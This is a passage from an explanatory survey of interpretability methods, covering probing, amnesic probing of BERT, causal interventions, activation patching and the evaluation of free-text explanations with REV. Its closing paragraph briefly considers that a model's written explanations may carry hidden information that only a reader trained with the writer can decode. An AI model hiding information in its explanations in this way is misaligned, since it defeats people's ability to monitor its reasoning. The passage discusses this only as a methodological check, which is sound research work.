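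A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, uses such information. They trained a linear classifier to detect a grammatical property in BERT's last layer, then removed the directions that the classifier used. They repeated this until a new classifier could do no better than always guessing the most common label, then checked how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

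| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe easily detected where phrases start, but removing this information did no harm. The control matters for the part-of-speech result because removing 585 random directions would also have done a lot of damage. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much BERT depended on the property, though six properties are too few to say much about the relationship in general.

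These results apply to one layer and one task. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needed them in the last. When the researchers masked the word that BERT had to predict, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) studies how information in a network affects its response to further training. A feature that doesn't affect the network's current output could still affect that response.

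A probe can find the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of such cases, compared with about 2% by chance. The answer was still in the activations but did not determine the output.

A model may also use only part of the information it represents. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) reports that audio-language models' answers reflect only some of the information about tone of voice in a late layer. Pushing the activations towards a particular tone, or replacing them with activations from a matching recording, changed the probabilities of the answers. So the models can respond to tone but normally give it too little weight.

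Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that predicts whether Google's language model Gemma-2-9B treats a statement as true. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that the probe weighted most and those that most affected the model's answer, and only about 12% were in both groups. Removing the shared features flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe weighted heavily and 1% for random ones. The contrast was smaller when they chose the features on half the data and tested them on the other half: 12% for shared features, 8.5% for probe-only features and 1% for random ones. The probe-only features therefore seem to have some effect, but their weight in the probe is a poor guide to how much the model uses them.

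For features without a word, the method has a practical advantage: researchers can remove an autoencoder's "feature 217" without knowing what it means.

### How interventions mislead

An intervention can fail to remove the feature. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) used separate probes to measure an intervention's *completeness*, how fully it changes the property it targets, and its *selectivity*, how far it leaves other properties alone. In BERT's last layer, the removal method that Elazar and colleagues used scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. A related method, which used the same classifiers but pushed the activation towards the opposite value, for example from singular to plural, scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity.

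So if removing a feature has no effect, some of it may still be there. But the low completeness may partly reflect the checking probes, which weren't trained on activations with the property erased. The subject of an ordinary English sentence is either singular or plural, so it isn't clear what an activation with neither property should look like. If a feature has an opposite, switching to that opposite is a clearer test than erasing the feature.

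A feature may also extend over several directions. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a model in which a probe worked well but changing the probe's single direction had no useful effect. The paper recommends trying a larger set of directions before concluding that the model doesn't use the information. But the larger intervention affected the model's general abilities as well as the target, which suggests the information was entangled with those abilities.

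Interventions can also exaggerate how much a feature matters. In *activation patching*, researchers copy all or part of an activation from one run of a model into another. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied methods that learn which part to copy. In one example, a small language model judged a film review. Copying one learned direction of its final state moved its answer three times as far as copying the whole state.

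They prove that, for small changes, the effects of parts of a state at right angles to each other add up to the effect of the whole state. If one part contributes 3 and the whole contributes 1, the rest must contribute −2. The learned part looks powerful because the method left out the parts with the opposite effect. When they trained the method to match the effect of the whole state instead of rewarding a bigger effect, most of the excess effect disappeared.

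Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the learned methods produced effects at places where copying the whole state had no significant effect. Earlier researchers had suggested that such an intervention can activate a pathway that is normally dormant, although others dispute this. If it does, the experiment shows what the model could be made to do with a feature, not what it was doing with it. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore recommend reporting the effect of copying the whole state alongside any learned intervention. This is especially important for unnamed features, which researchers often find by searching for whatever changes the output most.

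### When there are no true concept values

The split needs the true value of every named concept, which free text doesn't provide. A radiologist can say whether a knee x-ray shows a bone spur. But for an explanation such as "the user seems to be a native Russian speaker", someone has to decide which claims the text makes and then find out whether they're true. A claim about what a model believes may have no independent answer to check against.

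*REV* (2022) evaluates written explanations without concept labels. It measures how much more each explanation helps a model predict the answer than an empty one that merely restates the question and answer. This can show that the explanation adds useful information, but not whether it does so through the ordinary meaning of its words. If "lack" leads the reading model to predict a short answer, the measure counts that as useful information, just as it would for the word "brief".

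The result also depends on the reader, since *REV* measures the information that a particular kind of model can use. One could therefore compare a reader trained with the writer against people who see only the text. If the trained reader predicts the model's behaviour much better, the text may contain hidden information, or the trained reader may just be better at prediction. Giving both a careful paraphrase would help to separate these explanations, because it should shrink any advantage that comes from the exact wording. An advantage that comes from swapped meanings could survive the paraphrase.
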